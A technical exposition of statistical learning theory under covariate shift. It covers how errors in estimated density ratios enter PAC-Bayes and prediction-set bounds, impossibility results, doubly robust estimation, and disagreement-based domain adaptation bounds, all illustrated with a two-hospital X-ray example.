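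Estimating the ratio on features instead of full images is useful when the hospitals differ in ways unrelated to the diagnosis. Suppose that in every region, 10% of the first hospital's X-rays and 50% of the second's come from a newer scanner, and the scanner affects neither the diagnoses nor the classifier's errors. A ratio of full images includes this difference, which raises the largest weight from 5 to 25 and reduces the archive's effective sample size from about 3,300 to 1,200. Features that ignore the scanner restore the original weights. Jiao and colleagues prove that the variance of the weighted loss cannot increase if the features keep everything in the image relevant to the label.

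Covariate shift can hold for the images but fail for the features if the features lose relevant information. For example, the features might distinguish outpatients from inpatients but not ward patients from intensive-care patients. If 20% of ward patients and 60% of intensive-care patients have pneumonia at both hospitals, but a larger share of the second hospital's inpatients are in intensive care, the frequency of pneumonia among inpatients could be 33% at the first hospital and 45% at the second. The probability of the label given the features then differs between the hospitals, even though the probability given the image is the same.

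Reweighting with the features' exact density ratio does not fix this, however large the sample. The ratio for inpatients is $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.67$, the average of the weights 1.5 and 5 over the source inpatients. The classifier errs on 20% of inpatients at the first hospital, so its weighted risk is $0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.20 = 0.17$, below the true 0.24.

Jiao and colleagues include this problem in their general error bound through a mismatch term, the average difference under the target between the two label probabilities given the features,

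$$b_\psi = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\,|S(y=1 \mid \psi(x)) - T(y=1 \mid \psi(x))|\,\big].$$

In the example, the term is $0.8 \times (0.45 - 0.333) \approx 0.093$. Measuring it directly requires target labels. The paper's main convergence theorem avoids the term by assuming that the learned features keep all the information relevant to the label. The theorem also assumes that the density ratio lies between two positive constants.

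Under these assumptions, the ratio's contribution to the error shrinks at about the rate $N^{-\beta/(2\beta + d)}$, where $N$ is the number of inputs used to fit the ratio, $\beta$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of features. With weighting in the original space, $d$ becomes the number of input variables. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels and $\beta = 2$, the exponent is 0.0002, so this part of the error barely shrinks as $N$ grows. With 16 features the exponent is 0.1, and halving this part of the error still takes about a thousand times as many inputs.

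In experiments on six datasets, weighting in feature space gave higher target accuracy than three alternatives: the same features with weights from the original space, the same features without weights, and original-space weighting without learned features. On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the accuracies were 91%, 82%, 85% and 72% respectively, so applying original-space weights to the learned features gave lower accuracy than using no weights. The advantage over other adaptation methods was less consistent. On photographs of objects from four collections, using networks pretrained on a large image dataset, the method was less accurate than all ten competitors on three of the four target collections.

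These tests measure the classifier's accuracy, not the error in the estimated ratio. They also use tempered weights, which may help train a good classifier but would bias a bound on its error rate.

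## How errors in the estimated ratio enter the bound

The weighted bounds still hold when the engineers use an estimated ratio, but the risk they bound is under the distribution defined by the estimated weights, which is not quite the second hospital's. A bound on the target risk needs an extra term for this difference, and unlabelled X-rays alone are not enough to determine how large that term must be.

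Suppose the engineers estimate the ratio as 0.286 for outpatients, 1.9 for ward patients and 4.2 for intensive-care patients. The outpatient estimate is correct, but the other two give ward patients too much weight and intensive-care patients too little.

| Region | Source probability | True weight $w$ | Estimate $\hat w$ | Error rate | Risk missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.05 | 0 |
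| Wards | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.10 | −0.008 |
| Intensive care | 0.1 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.40 | 0.032 |

The last column is the source probability times $w - \hat w$ times the error rate. The estimated weights correctly average 1 under the source, so a normalisation check would not detect the errors in them. But the weighted risk is $0.01 + 0.038 + 0.168 = 0.216$, 0.024 below the target risk of 0.24.

### Ratio bias and sampling error

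Write $R_{\hat w}(h) = \mathbb{E}_S[\hat w(x)\,\ell(h,z)]$ for the weighted risk with the estimated ratio, and $\hat R_{\hat w}(h)$ for its average on the labelled sample. Adding and subtracting $R_{\hat w}$ gives

$$R_T(\rho) - \hat R_{\hat w}(\rho) = \underbrace{R_T(\rho) - R_{\hat w}(\rho)}_{\text{ratio bias}} + \underbrace{R_{\hat w}(\rho) - \hat R_{\hat w}(\rho)}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

Enabe and Provasi build their analysis on this split. The weighted PAC-Bayes bounds control the sampling error, with $\hat w$ and its largest value in place of $w$ and $B$. The ratio bias must be added to these bounds and does not depend on $n$. As the number of labelled X-rays grows, the weighted average approaches $R_{\hat w} = 0.216$ rather than the target risk of 0.24. With 10,000 X-rays and a divergence of 50, the Bernoulli-KL bound on $R_{\hat w}$ is 0.331, which is above the target risk only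 because the bound is loose. The bound falls to 0.24 with about 190,000 X-rays and to 0.226 with a million. Someone who left out the ratio bias would then report an upper limit below the target risk, and this error becomes more likely as the sample grows.

Reducing the bias requires a more accurate estimate of the ratio, which usually requires more unlabelled data. The convergence rates of Jiao and colleagues have the same structure, with one term that shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows and another that shrinks only as the number of inputs used to fit the ratio grows.

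### Keeping the two samples apart

The sampling-error bound holds only if $\hat w$ does not depend on the labelled sample used in the bound. The exponential-moment step treats the weighted losses $\hat w(x_i)\,\ell(h,z_i)$ as independent draws with mean $R_{\hat w}(h)$. If the engineers fit $\hat w$ to the same X-rays, each weight depends on the whole sample and the step is no longer valid. For instance, if an overfitted network gives all of those X-rays near-zero weights, the weighted empirical risk is near zero for every classifier, however bad.

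The same rule covers choices that affect the ratio, such as the clipping threshold, the kernel width and the number of training steps. Engineers who want to compare $k$ ratios on the bound sample can fix all $k$ beforehand and use $\delta/k$ for each. This accounts for the sampling error but not the bias, and picking the ratio with the lowest bound tends to favour one that underweights difficult patients.

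### Limits on the ratio bias

By the reweighting identity the ratio bias of a single model is

$$R_T(h) - R_{\hat w}(h) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[(w - \hat w)\,\ell(h,z)\big].$$

Since the loss is at most 1, this is no larger than the average absolute error of the ratio, known as its $L_1$ distance:

$$|R_T(h) - R_{\hat w}(h)| \le \mathbb{E}_S|w - \hat w|.$$

In the example, the distance is $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. This is nearly seven times the actual bias, partly because errors in opposite directions add up in the distance instead of offsetting each other.

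If $\hat w$ also averages 1 under the source, the limit can be halved. The average of $w - \hat w$ is then zero, so subtracting ½ from the loss changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(w-\hat w)\,\ell\big] = \mathbb{E}_S\big[(w-\hat w)(\ell - \tfrac12)\big] \le \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S|w-\hat w|.$$

The last step uses $|\ell - \tfrac12| \le \tfrac12$, which is true for any loss between 0 and 1. The limit falls to 0.08 and can't be lowered further without knowing something about the classifier, because one that misread every intensive-care X-ray and no others would have a ratio bias of exactly $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$.

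Errors in $\hat w$ can make the bound fail only where $\hat w$ is smaller than $w$. For any estimate, normalised or not, the bias is at most $\mathbb{E}_S[\max(w - \hat w, 0)]$. When $\hat w$ never exceeds $w$, this quantity is the missing-mass correction for clipped weights.

A third limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$|R_T(h) - R_{\hat w}(h)| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(w-\hat w)^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\ell(h,z)^2\big]}.$$

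The first factor is the $L_2$ distance between the ratios, here $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.16 + 0.1 \times 0.64} \approx 0.310$. For the 0–1 loss, the second factor is the square root of the source risk, $\sqrt{0.095} \approx 0.308$, so the limit is about 0.095. This limit would be lower than the halved $L_1$ limit if the classifier's source risk were below about 0.067. The engineers can also bound the source risk with the ordinary theorem, and using the Bernoulli-KL value of 0.130 instead of 0.095 gives a limit of about 0.11.

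All three limits extend to a posterior by averaging over its models. Adding the halved limit of 0.08 to the Bernoulli-KL bound of 0.331 gives a bound of 0.411 on the target risk, compared with 0.373 when the exact ratio is used. However, calculating the 0.08 requires the true weights, which the engineers do not have.

### Why the data cannot supply the missing number

The squared $L_2$ distance is twice the least-squares objective $Q$ plus the second moment of the true ratio, which is unknown. In the example, the engineers can estimate $2Q(\hat w) = 2.543 - 5.454 = -2.911$ from unlabelled X-rays. They cannot calculate the squared distance of 0.096 because that requires adding the second moment, 3.007.

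An upper limit on the second moment is enough to bound the bias, but it has to be very tight. If we knew only that $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is at most 3.5, the squared distance could be as large as 0.589, and the limit on the bias would be 0.24 instead of 0.095. Sampling error makes this worse. With 10,000 source and 2,000 target inputs, the estimate of −2.911 has a standard deviation of about 0.09, almost as large as the true squared distance.

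A better objective would not help, because differences between the hospitals can be undetectable in unlabelled data. Suppose that 40% of the intensive-care images at the first hospital are of a difficult kind that the classifier always misreads, and that it reads the rest correctly. At the second hospital, the difficult kind makes up 60%. The true weights are then 7.5 for the difficult images and 3.3 for the others, the average weight in intensive care is still 5, and the target risk is 0.34. Covariate shift and overlap both hold. If no method can separate the two kinds from a finite number of images, the unlabelled X-rays are consistent with a weight of 5 throughout intensive care and a target risk of 0.24.

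*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves a form of this difficulty for prediction sets, which list candidate labels for an input. A PAC prediction set leaves out the true label for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of target inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data used to build it. If a method meets this guarantee under every covariate shift, and inputs and labels are continuous, its sets must include almost every label value for at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ of the target inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a prediction set for blood pressure would have to contain almost any given value for at least 85% of patients. Qiu et al. note that a similar result holds for discrete labels.

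A computable bound on the target risk that held under every covariate shift would contradict this result unless it was nearly vacuous, because one could use it to choose a prediction set. One would define the loss as 1 when the true label falls outside the set, compute the bound for sets of many sizes at once, and keep the smallest set whose bound is below 0.1. In *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prove a closely related impossibility theorem, that a useful finite-sample guarantee requires complete advance knowledge of either the ratio or the distribution of labels given inputs. Both groups then settle for guarantees that become correct only as the sample grows.

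### What an assumption about the ratio can buy

The impossibility results apply to methods that must work for every density ratio. If the engineers are willing to rule out some ratios, they can obtain a numerical bound.

A narrow model class does the most to limit error in the estimated ratio. Suppose that in the Gaussian example the engineers know everything except the target mean $\mu$. The average of 2,000 target inputs is within 0.044 of $\mu$ with 95% confidence. Plugging that average into the formula for the ratio gives a halved $L_1$ distance of at most 0.018, so the engineers could account for the error by adding 0.018 to their bound. The guarantee then depends on the target being exactly normal with unit variance, which is implausible for X-rays.

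Smoothness assumptions are easier to accept, but convergence rates with unknown constants give no number to add to the bound. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, instead turn a smoothness assumption into a confidence interval for every weight. They divide the inputs into bins and count how many source and target inputs fall into each. Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact confidence intervals for a proportion, then limit each bin's source probability $s$ and target probability $t$. A constant $E$ limits how much the two densities vary within a bin, and the weight of every input in the bin lies between

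$$\frac{\max(t_{\text{low}} - E,\,0)}{s_{\text{high}} + E} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{t_{\text{high}} + E}{\max(s_{\text{low}} - E,\,0)}.$$

For their prediction sets, they use rejection sampling, which keeps each labelled source example with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the kept examples follow the target distribution. Because each weight is known only to within an interval, they assume the worst case, taking the upper end for examples whose label the set misses and the lower end for the rest. If the intervals fail with probability $\delta_w$ and the final bound with probability $\delta_C$, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - \delta_w - \delta_C$.

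The idea also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, and is even simpler there. The weighted empirical risk involves only losses, which are never negative, so only the upper ends $\bar w(x)$ of the intervals are needed. Whenever the intervals contain the true ratios, $\hat R_w(\rho) \le \hat R_{\bar w}(\rho)$ and the largest upper end is at least $B$, so the bound needs no extra term for ratio bias.

Suppose the engineers accept that the ratio is constant within each of the three regions, so $E = 0$. They have 10,000 separate source X-rays and 2,000 from the target, and the observed shares equal the true ones. Using half of $\delta = 0.05$ for the intervals gives upper ends of about 0.33, 1.7 and 5.7. The weighted empirical risk rises from 0.24 to 0.276, and the Bernoulli-KL bound with the other half of $\delta$ is about 0.43. This is less than 0.06 above the 0.373 they would have had if they knew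 the ratio.

The interval method also relaxes the splitting rule. Park and colleagues point out that the same source inputs can be used both to construct the intervals and to compute the final guarantee. This works because the guarantee is about the true weights, which are fixed, and the intervals only have to contain them. The probability that either step fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, even if the samples overlap.

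The upper limits on the weights depend on $E$ and the bins. With $E = 0.01$, the upper weight for intensive care rises from 5.7 to 6.6. For a group that makes up 1 in 10,000 source X-rays, the weight has no finite upper limit even with $E = 0.001$. If we make $E$ small enough by dividing up the input space, the number of bins grows exponentially with the dimension. Ten intervals along each of 16 features would make $10^{16}$ bins. Park and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell source from target and sort the inputs into ten bins by the weight it implies. They set $E$ to 0.001 and acknowledge that there is no systematic way to choose it, so the formal guarantee depends on an unverified assumption.

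Their experiments suggest that the intervals still matter in practice. On DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and six styles, they built prediction sets from all six styles for use on one of them, with a permitted error of 10%. For sketches, the plain estimates from the ten bins gave an average error of 10.5% over 100 trials. The intervals reduced this to 7.8% but increased the average set size from 26 labels to 40. Across all eight shifts tested, including two on the ImageNet photographs, the average error with intervals stayed below 10%. The sets were largest for infographics, with an average of 216 of the 345 labels.

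The smoothness assumption is unnecessary when the inputs fall into a few known classes. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) treats a different shift, in which the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Each class then has one weight, and the weights solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients can be estimated. The method puts a confidence interval around each coefficient and carries the intervals through Gaussian elimination to get an interval for each weight.

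### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of limiting the ratio bias, one can try to make it smaller with a second estimate. Let $e_h(x)$ be the expected loss of model $h$ on input $x$. Under covariate shift it is the same function at both hospitals. Suppose the engineers have a rough guess $g_h(x)$ at it, known as a pilot estimate. They can average the guess over the target inputs and use the weighted source labels only to correct it:

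$$\hat R_{\text{dr}}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_h(x_j^T) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(x_i)\big(\ell(h,z_i) - g_h(x_i)\big).$$

If $\hat w$ and $g_h$ come from separate data, the expectation of this estimate differs from the target risk by

$$\mathbb{E}_T[e_h - g_h] - \mathbb{E}_S\big[\hat w\,(e_h - g_h)\big] = \mathbb{E}_S\big[(w-\hat w)(e_h - g_h)\big].$$

The error in the ratio now multiplies the error in the guess rather than the whole loss. If either error is zero, the bias is zero, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. In the example, the true error rates are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. If the guessed rates are 0.06, 0.13 and 0.36, the estimate is 0.2344, and the bias falls from 0.024 to 0.0056 with the same faulty weights.

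A PAC-Bayes bound requires a guess $g_h(x)$ for every model $h$ in the posterior. One estimate of the label probabilities provides all of these guesses, since $g_h(x)$ can be the estimated probability that $h$ is wrong on $x$. With two possible diagnoses, the error in each guess is the same size as the error in the estimated label probability.

Masahiro Kato, Kota Matsui and Ryo Inokuchi proposed a version for regression under covariate shift in 2023, and Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, give the first finite-sample analysis of it. They use the squared loss and assume that the model class contains the true regression function $f^*$. With a pilot regression $\hat f_0$, the excess target risk of the fitted model, meaning its target risk minus that of $f^*$, is at most

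$$4\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w - w)^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat f_0 - f^*)^2\big]}$$

plus sampling terms that shrink as $n$ and $m$ grow. A later version of the work, *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026), spells out the gain in speed. If both errors fall like $n^{-1/4}$, their product falls like $n^{-1/2}$, while the corresponding bound for plain weighting would fall only like $n^{-1/4}$.

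The theorem is useful for what it establishes about rates, but it does not give the engineers a certificate they could compute, because both factors involve unknown functions. Its constants are also large. With weights up to 5, outcomes and predictions between −1 and 1, 10,000 labelled inputs, 2,000 target inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, one of the sampling terms alone is 6.7, although the excess risk can never exceed 4.

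Lee and Ma also consider parametric models, for which an informal statement in the 2026 version gives a rate of $1/n$ regardless of the quality of the two pilots. This rate cannot hold for arbitrary pilots. For example, if there is no shift, $\hat w$ is ½ everywhere, and the model is a single constant, then the doubly robust fit converges to the midpoint between the correct constant and the pilot's constant.

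The engineers can bound the guess's part of the product by using source labels to estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[(\ell - g_h)^2]$, which is never smaller than $\mathbb{E}_S[(e_h - g_h)^2]$. But this quantity also includes the randomness of the individual errors, which no guess can remove. In the example its square root is 0.275, compared with 0.308 without any guess and 0.020 for the guess's actual error. So even if the engineers knew the $L_2$ distance of the ratio, doubly robust estimation would lower the limit they could prove only from 0.095 to 0.085, although it improves the estimate itself a great deal.

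### How far ratio error moves the posterior

The engineers also use the estimated weights to train, so an error in the ratio changes which posterior they end up with. Enabe and Provasi prove a stability theorem for this effect. Take two ratios $\hat w$ and $\hat w'$, and let $\rho$ and $\rho'$ be the Gibbs posteriors that they produce from the same prior, sample and exponent $\lambda$. Write

$$\Delta = \sup_h \big|\hat R_{\hat w}(h) - \hat R_{\hat w'}(h)\big| \le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big|\hat w(x_i) - \hat w'(x_i)\big|.$$

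The total variation distance between the posteriors, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of models, satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(\rho,\rho') \le \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta.$$

The proof bounds the KL divergence between the two Gibbs posteriors by $\lambda^2\Delta^2/2$ using Hoeffding's lemma, then applies Pinsker's inequality. A second part of the theorem bounds the difference in target risk by $\lambda\Delta$ plus multiples of the $L_2$ distances between $\hat w$, $\hat w'$ and $w$. For losses between 0 and 1, the $L_2$ terms are unnecessary because the target risks of two posteriors differ by at most their total variation distance.

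The weak point is $\lambda$, which grows in proportion to the sample size $n$. Enabe and Provasi write it as $\beta$ and set it to $(2n-1)/\eta$ for a constant $\eta$. In the example with 10,000 X-rays, $\lambda$ is 800 and the average difference between the estimated and true weights is 0.16, so the limit on the total variation distance is 64, although total variation cannot exceed 1. The limit shrinks as $n$ grows only if the ratio error falls faster than $1/n$. Even an estimator whose error falls like $N^{-1/2}$ in the number $N$ of unlabelled inputs would need $N$ to grow faster than $n^2$.

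The growth of $\lambda$ reflects something real, since a Gibbs posterior with a large exponent can switch from one model to another when their weighted risks change only slightly. Such a switch need not do much harm, because the two models were nearly tied. The training objective $J$, the weighted empirical risk plus $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)/\lambda$, makes this precise. Replacing $w$ by $\hat w$ changes the objective of any posterior by at most $\Delta$, where $\Delta$ now compares $\hat w$ with the true ratio. If $\rho_{\hat w}$ minimises the objective with the estimated weights and $\rho_w$ the one with the true weights, then

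$$J_w(\rho_{\hat w}) \le J_{\hat w}(\rho_{\hat w}) + \Delta \le J_{\hat w}(\rho_w) + \Delta \le J_w(\rho_w) + 2\Delta.$$

The factor $\lambda$ does not appear here. Both sets of weights average 1 on the archive, so $\Delta$ is at most 0.08 by the halving argument, and training with the faulty weights raises the objective by at most 0.16, whatever the sample size.

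## Bounds that use one measure of shift instead of a weight per example

Most bounds for domain adaptation combine an unweighted source sample with a single number for the difference between the source and target distributions. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 bounds and found that 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, even under covariate shift and overlap. None of the surveyed papers had computed the full value of its own bound.

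The main PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind come from Pascal Germain, Amaury Habrard, François Laviolette and Emilie Morvant. These bounds use the fact that a posterior is a distribution over many classifiers. If two of the classifiers give different diagnoses for the same X-ray, the engineers know that at least one is wrong without having a label.

### Disagreement and joint error

Suppose there are two possible labels and the loss is 0–1. Draw two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ independently from $\rho$. For a distribution $D$, which can be the source or the target, the expected disagreement and the expected joint error are

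$$d_D(\rho) = \Pr[h(x) \ne h'(x)], \qquad e_D(\rho) = \Pr[h(x) \ne y \text{ and } h'(x) \ne y].$$

When the two classifiers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, both are wrong or neither is. The expected number of wrong classifiers is therefore $d_D + 2e_D$. It is also twice the risk, so

$$R_D(\rho) = \tfrac12 d_D(\rho) + e_D(\rho).$$

Only the joint error requires labels, so the engineers can estimate half the target disagreement from the second hospital's unlabelled X-rays.

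How much this helps depends on the posterior. If the posterior puts all its mass on the single classifier of the three-region example, the disagreement is zero and the joint error equals the risk. Suppose instead that it spreads over many classifiers with the same error rates and independent mistakes, so that 40% of them misread any given intensive-care X-ray. Two classifiers drawn from it then disagree on such an X-ray with probability $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ and are both wrong with probability 0.16.

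| Posterior | $\tfrac12 d_S$ | $e_S$ | $\tfrac12 d_T$ | $e_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Independent mistakes | 0.075 | 0.020 | 0.156 | 0.084 |

### The additive bounds

The four authors' 2013 bound adds the change in disagreement to the source risk. Write $\mathrm{dis}_\rho = |d_T(\rho) - d_S(\rho)|$, and let $\rho^*$ be the posterior with the lowest target risk. Then

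$$R_T(\rho) \le R_S(\rho) + \mathrm{dis}_\rho + \Big[R_T(\rho^*) + d_T(\rho,\rho^*) + d_S(\rho,\rho^*)\Big],$$

where $d_D(\rho,\rho^*)$ is the disagreement between one classifier from each posterior. The change in disagreement is an average over pairs, so it is never larger than the worst-case change over all pairs that Shai Ben-David and colleagues had used, and it is far easier to compute.

The term in brackets requires target labels and is very large. A classifier drawn from $\rho$ can be wrong only if the one drawn from $\rho^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $R_T(\rho^*) + d_T(\rho,\rho^*)$ is at least the target risk. Everything else in the formula makes the bound looser. Germain, Habrard and colleagues point out in *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015) that the bound stays loose even when source and target are identical.

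Their improved version follows from subtracting the risk identity for the source from the one for the target and taking absolute values:

$$R_T(\rho) \le R_S(\rho) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{dis}_\rho + \lambda_\rho, \qquad \lambda_\rho = |e_T(\rho) - e_S(\rho)|.$$

If the distributions are equal, both added terms vanish. Calculating $\lambda_\rho$ still requires target labels. For a single classifier, the disagreement terms are zero and $\lambda_\rho$ is the change in risk that the engineers want to know, so the bound becomes $R_T \le R_S + |R_T - R_S|$. When the mistakes are independent, the unlabelled X-rays account for 0.081 of the 0.145 increase in risk from source to target, and $\lambda_\rho$ accounts for the other 0.064.

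If the engineers know the second moment of the weights, they can limit $\lambda_\rho$ without target labels. Under covariate shift and overlap, the same 2015 paper's limit is

$$\lambda_\rho \le \sqrt{\big(\mathbb{E}_S[w^2] - 1\big)\, e_S(\rho)}.$$

For the single classifier this gives 0.44, three times the actual value of 0.145, and a bound of 0.53 on the target risk.

In the finite-sample version, shift does not multiply the complexity term. Germain and colleagues prove that for equal sample sizes $n = m$ and any fixed $\omega, a > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

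$$R_T(\rho) \le \omega' \hat R_S(\rho) + \frac{a'}{2}\,\widehat{\mathrm{dis}}_\rho + \Big(\frac{\omega'}{\omega} + \frac{a'}{a}\Big)\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(3/\delta)}{n} + \lambda_\rho + \frac{a'-1}{2},$$

with $\omega' = \omega/(1-e^{-\omega})$ and $a' = 2a/(1-e^{-2a})$. For the single classifier, with 10,000 X-rays from each hospital, a divergence of 50 and $\delta = 0.05$, the best constants give about 0.39. Of this, 0.145 is $\lambda_\rho$. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) derives three finite-sample versions, and *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multi-view learning* (2024) carries the approach over to data with several descriptions of each example.

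With three or more labels, two wrong classifiers can disagree, so the risk identity fails and the improved additive bound can be false. For example, two equally likely classifiers might both misclassify the same 40% of source images but give them different wrong labels. On the target, they might give the same wrong label to 30% of images, with exactly one wrong on another 40%. Disagreement is 0.2 and joint error is 0.4 in both distributions, so the bound equals the source risk of 0.4, but the target risk is 0.5.

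In *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) prove an additive bound that holds for any number of labels. They measure shift by taking a classifier $h$ from the posterior and finding the classifier $h'$ whose disagreement with $h$ changes most between the two samples. Finding $h'$ means training another network for each $h$, and imperfect training makes the estimated shift too small. The bound also includes the lowest total error that a single classifier could reach on the two samples, which again requires target labels.

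Across more than 12,000 trained models, the rank correlation between the measured shift and the actual difference in error was 0.58. It ranged from 0.14 on two image collections to 0.78 on text about how sentences relate. The measure therefore gives some indication of which shifts are harmful, but it is not reliable on every kind of data.

### Multiplying the joint error

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, leave the target disagreement as it is, since unlabelled data can supply it, and bound only the target joint error. Let $r(z)$ be the share of the posterior that is wrong on example $z$. Two independent draws are both wrong with probability $r(z)^2$, so under covariate shift and overlap the reweighting identity gives

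$$e_T(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,r(z)^2\big].$$

Hölder's inequality separates the weight from the error. For $q > 1$ and $p = q/(q-1)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[w\,r^2\big] \le \big(\mathbb{E}_S[w^q]\big)^{1/q}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_S[r^{2p}]\big)^{1/p} \le \beta_q\; e_S(\rho)^{1-1/q}, \qquad \beta_q = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[w^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

The last step uses $r^{2p} \le r^2$, which is true because $r$ is at most 1. Adding back the disagreement gives

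$$R_T(\rho) \le \tfrac12 d_T(\rho) + \beta_q\, e_S(\rho)^{1-1/q} + \eta.$$

The paper states the theorem for every $q > 0$, but Hölder's inequality requires $q \ge 1$, and the bound is vacuous at $q = 1$.

The term $\eta$ covers target regions with no source probability. It equals the target probability of those regions times the highest error rate of any classifier there, so it is at most that probability. It is zero under overlap. If the first hospital had no intensive care unit and its other X-rays kept their proportions, $\eta$ could be as large as 0.5, which would make the bound for the single classifier 0.58.

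As $q$ goes to infinity, $\beta_q$ approaches the largest weight $B$ and the exponent on the joint error approaches 1. For the single classifier, this gives a bound of $5 \times 0.095 = 0.475$. At $q = 2$ the bound is slightly looser, at $\sqrt{3.007 \times 0.095} \approx 0.53$. A smaller $q$ helps when the largest weights are rare. When the source includes the patient group with weight 50, which makes up 1 in 10,000 source X-rays, the bound is 4.75 at $q = \infty$ and 0.55 at $q = 2$.

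With independent mistakes, the bound at $q = \infty$ is 0.255, much closer to the target risk of 0.24. The source joint error is only 0.020, so multiplying it by 5 adds about 0.099 to the 0.156 from target disagreement. The method therefore suits diverse posteriors better than a narrow distribution around one trained neural network, which is close to the single-classifier case.

For $q = \infty$ the paper also gives a finite-sample bound. For any fixed $b, c > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

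$$R_T(\rho) \le \frac{c'}{2}\,\hat d_T(\rho) + b'\,\hat e_S(\rho) + \eta + \Big(\frac{c'}{mc} + \frac{b'}{nb}\Big)\Big(2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big),$$

with $c' = c/(1-e^{-c})$ and $b' = B\,b/(1-e^{-b})$. The divergence appears twice because the proof applies a PAC-Bayes theorem to pairs of classifiers, and a pair has twice the divergence of a single draw. $B$ multiplies both the joint error and the source part of the complexity term.

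With 10,000 labelled source X-rays, 2,000 from the target, a divergence of 50 and the best $b$ and $c$, the 2016 bound is about 0.78 for the single classifier and 0.56 for the diverse posterior, whose classifiers make independent mistakes. This gap of about 0.22 is the same as before sampling error was included, but the bound for the diverse posterior is no longer close to the target risk of 0.24. The Bernoulli-KL bound with a weight per example gives 0.373 for either posterior.

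This bound also holds with more than two labels. The risk is then at most $\tfrac12 d_T + e_T$ rather than equal to it, which is enough for the proof.

### PBDA and DALC

Both lines of work led to training algorithms for linear classifiers. The posterior is a unit-variance Gaussian centred at the classifier's weight vector $v$, so its majority vote makes the same predictions as the classifier. Let $y$ be the label, $-1$ or $+1$, let $t = v \cdot x/\|x\|$ be the signed margin, and let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. A draw from the posterior is wrong with probability $\Phi(yt)$. Two independent draws are both wrong with probability $\Phi(yt)^2$, and they disagree with probability $2\Phi(t)\Phi(-t)$.

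PBDA, from the 2013 work, minimises the source risk plus a multiple of the change in disagreement and a penalty on $\|v\|^2$. DALC, from the 2016 paper, minimises

$$C_1 \sum_{\text{source}} \Phi(y_i t_i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{\text{target}} 2\,\Phi(t_j)\,\Phi(-t_j) + \|v\|^2.$$

The target sum is smallest when the target inputs lie far from the decision boundary. DALC will therefore allow some source errors to place the boundary in a gap in the target data. PBDA only reduces the difference in disagreement between the source and target samples. In a two-dimensional test by Germain and colleagues, the classifier with the best target accuracy had nearly the lowest target disagreement but nearly the largest difference in disagreement between the samples.

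The experiments used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with training on one product type and testing on another. The average error over the twelve training-test pairs was 20.0% for DALC, 20.8% for PBDA and 23.1% for a support vector machine without adaptation. A significance test gave an 89.5% probability that DALC beats PBDA, below the usual 95% threshold.

These are error rates, not values of the bounds. PBDA omits $\lambda_\rho$, and DALC treats the largest weight as a setting to tune. Both algorithms were tuned without target labels, by training a classifier on the target inputs with the labels each algorithm predicted and then testing that classifier on the source. A low error in these tests supports the training objective, but the engineers would still need a limit on $B$ to certify the result.

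### Maximum mean discrepancy

Breitholtz and Johansson also adapt a bound that uses no density ratio at all. The expected loss of $h$ on input $x$, here written $\ell_h(x)$, is the same at both hospitals under covariate shift, so

$$R_T(h) - R_S(h) = \mathbb{E}_T[\ell_h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_S[\ell_h(x)].$$

If $\ell_h$ belongs to some class of smooth functions, the difference is at most the largest difference in means over that class. For the functions of norm at most 1 that a kernel $k$ defines, the largest difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It has a simple formula,

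$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x_S,x_S')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x_S,x_T)] + \mathbb{E}[k(x_T,x_T')],$$

where $x_S, x_S'$ are independent source inputs and $x_T, x_T'$ independent target inputs. The kernel measures similarity, so the MMD is large when inputs resemble others from their own hospital more than those from the other one.

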